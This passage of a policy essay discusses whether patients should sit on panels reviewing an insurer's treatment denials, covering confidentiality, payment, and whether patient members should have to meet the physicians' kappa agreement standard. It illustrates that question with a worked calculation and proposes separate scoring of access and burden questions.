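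Confidentiality is a problem because the files contain other people's medical records. Removing names will not always hide the identity of a patient with a rare disease in a small town. Patient members should accept the same legal duties and penalties as the physicians, and the agency could ask for consent before sharing the most sensitive files. There is no obvious reason to expect patients to be more careless than professionals. On the ethics boards, community members who reviewed applications paid more attention to confidentiality than their colleagues did. Protecting the insurer's trade secrets is a weaker reason to exclude patients, since panel members don't need the system's code to judge a denial.

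Pay affects who can take part. Zuckerman describes how members of the public had to travel to FDA meetings at their own expense, often to speak for only a few minutes, while companies often paid the travel costs of people who supported approval, which favoured speakers the companies liked. *Engaging community health center advisors to identify research priorities for health equity* describes a California project that paid all its advisers $125 an hour, whether they were patients, clinicians or researchers. At that rate, a patient who spent 50 hours reading 200 files would earn $6,250. The money should come from the pooled fund that pays the physicians, because a patient who depends on the insurer for her fee has the same conflict of interest she was meant to counteract.

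### Should patients have to pass the same test?

A certifier might require every panel member to reach the same level of agreement (kappa) with the senior physicians' verdicts. That seems fair and would stop the insurer from dismissing the patients as unqualified, but it could exclude patients for the judgments that justified giving them a seat.

Suppose a patient takes the 200-file exam, in which the physicians consider 40 denials wrongful. She finds all 40. She also objects to 36 others because the treatment offered instead was too far away for the patient to reach. Then

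- observed agreement = (40 + 124) / 200 = 0.82
- chance agreement = 0.38 × 0.20 + 0.62 × 0.80 = 0.572
- kappa = 0.248 / 0.428 = 0.58

The patient fails if the pass mark is 0.60. Her kappa is close to the 0.57 of the earlier candidate, who missed ten wrongful denials and made 20 false findings. The scores don't show that his mistakes were scattered while she consistently disagreed about one question. Calibration would probably raise her score by teaching her to ignore distance, but a patient who had learned to agree with the physicians on nearly every file would add little to the panel.

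Dropping the test would be a mistake too. If a patient member misreads dates or thinks the insurer must pay for anything a doctor requests, her objections will waste the second reviewers' time. In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *FDA Advisory Boards vote on approving new drugs*, Suzanne Robotti, a consumer representative on the FDA's committees, describes her role as that of a generalist who can evaluate clinical trials but isn't an expert on any one disease. By a similar standard, the insurer would look for someone who can follow a file and a policy, knows what she can't judge, and can explain an objection.

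Affected users could have a separate role on the panel, without a vote on the medical verdict. Germany's assessments of new drugs offer a partial model. According to *HTA decision-making for drugs for rare diseases*, the committee there has standing patient members, who can't vote, and adds others who know the topic for a single review. The insurer's panel could similarly bring in someone who has had a stroke when it examines rehabilitation denials. If this role included the power to order a second review, it could have more effect than a vote that matters only when the physicians split three to two. Without that power, it would be much like consultations that collect comments but lead to no action.

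The alternative is to have patients score some questions separately. All reviewers would answer the factual questions, such as whether the record shows six weeks of physiotherapy, and would have to meet the same standard on them. Patients would also judge whether the treatment offered was within reach, whether the letter explained how to appeal, and how heavy a burden the denial imposed. The report would show these scores beside the physicians' verdicts, without averaging the two. If patients found that 36 justified denials had left people with no treatment they could reach, the insurer could have a problem to fix even if it had followed its policy in every case.

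For these questions, a certifier can check whether each patient is consistent with herself, since there is no reason to require her to agree with the physicians or even with the other patient. The certifier can do this by slipping 20 old files back into her pile a few months later. If she gives very different answers the second time and can't say why, her scores reflect mood or fatigue more than experience. If she gives the same answers and the physicians still disagree, the panel should publish both sets of answers.

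Separate scoring makes better use of affected users' knowledge than of their stake in the outcome, because a score alone can't stop a captured panel from clearing a bad denial. To get both benefits, a panel also needs to let these users order a second review. It should keep the entry test short and free. Costanza-Chock and colleagues warn that accrediting auditors could exclude community groups with direct experience of harmful systems, and a 50-hour exam would rule out most people who are ill, employed or looking after someone.
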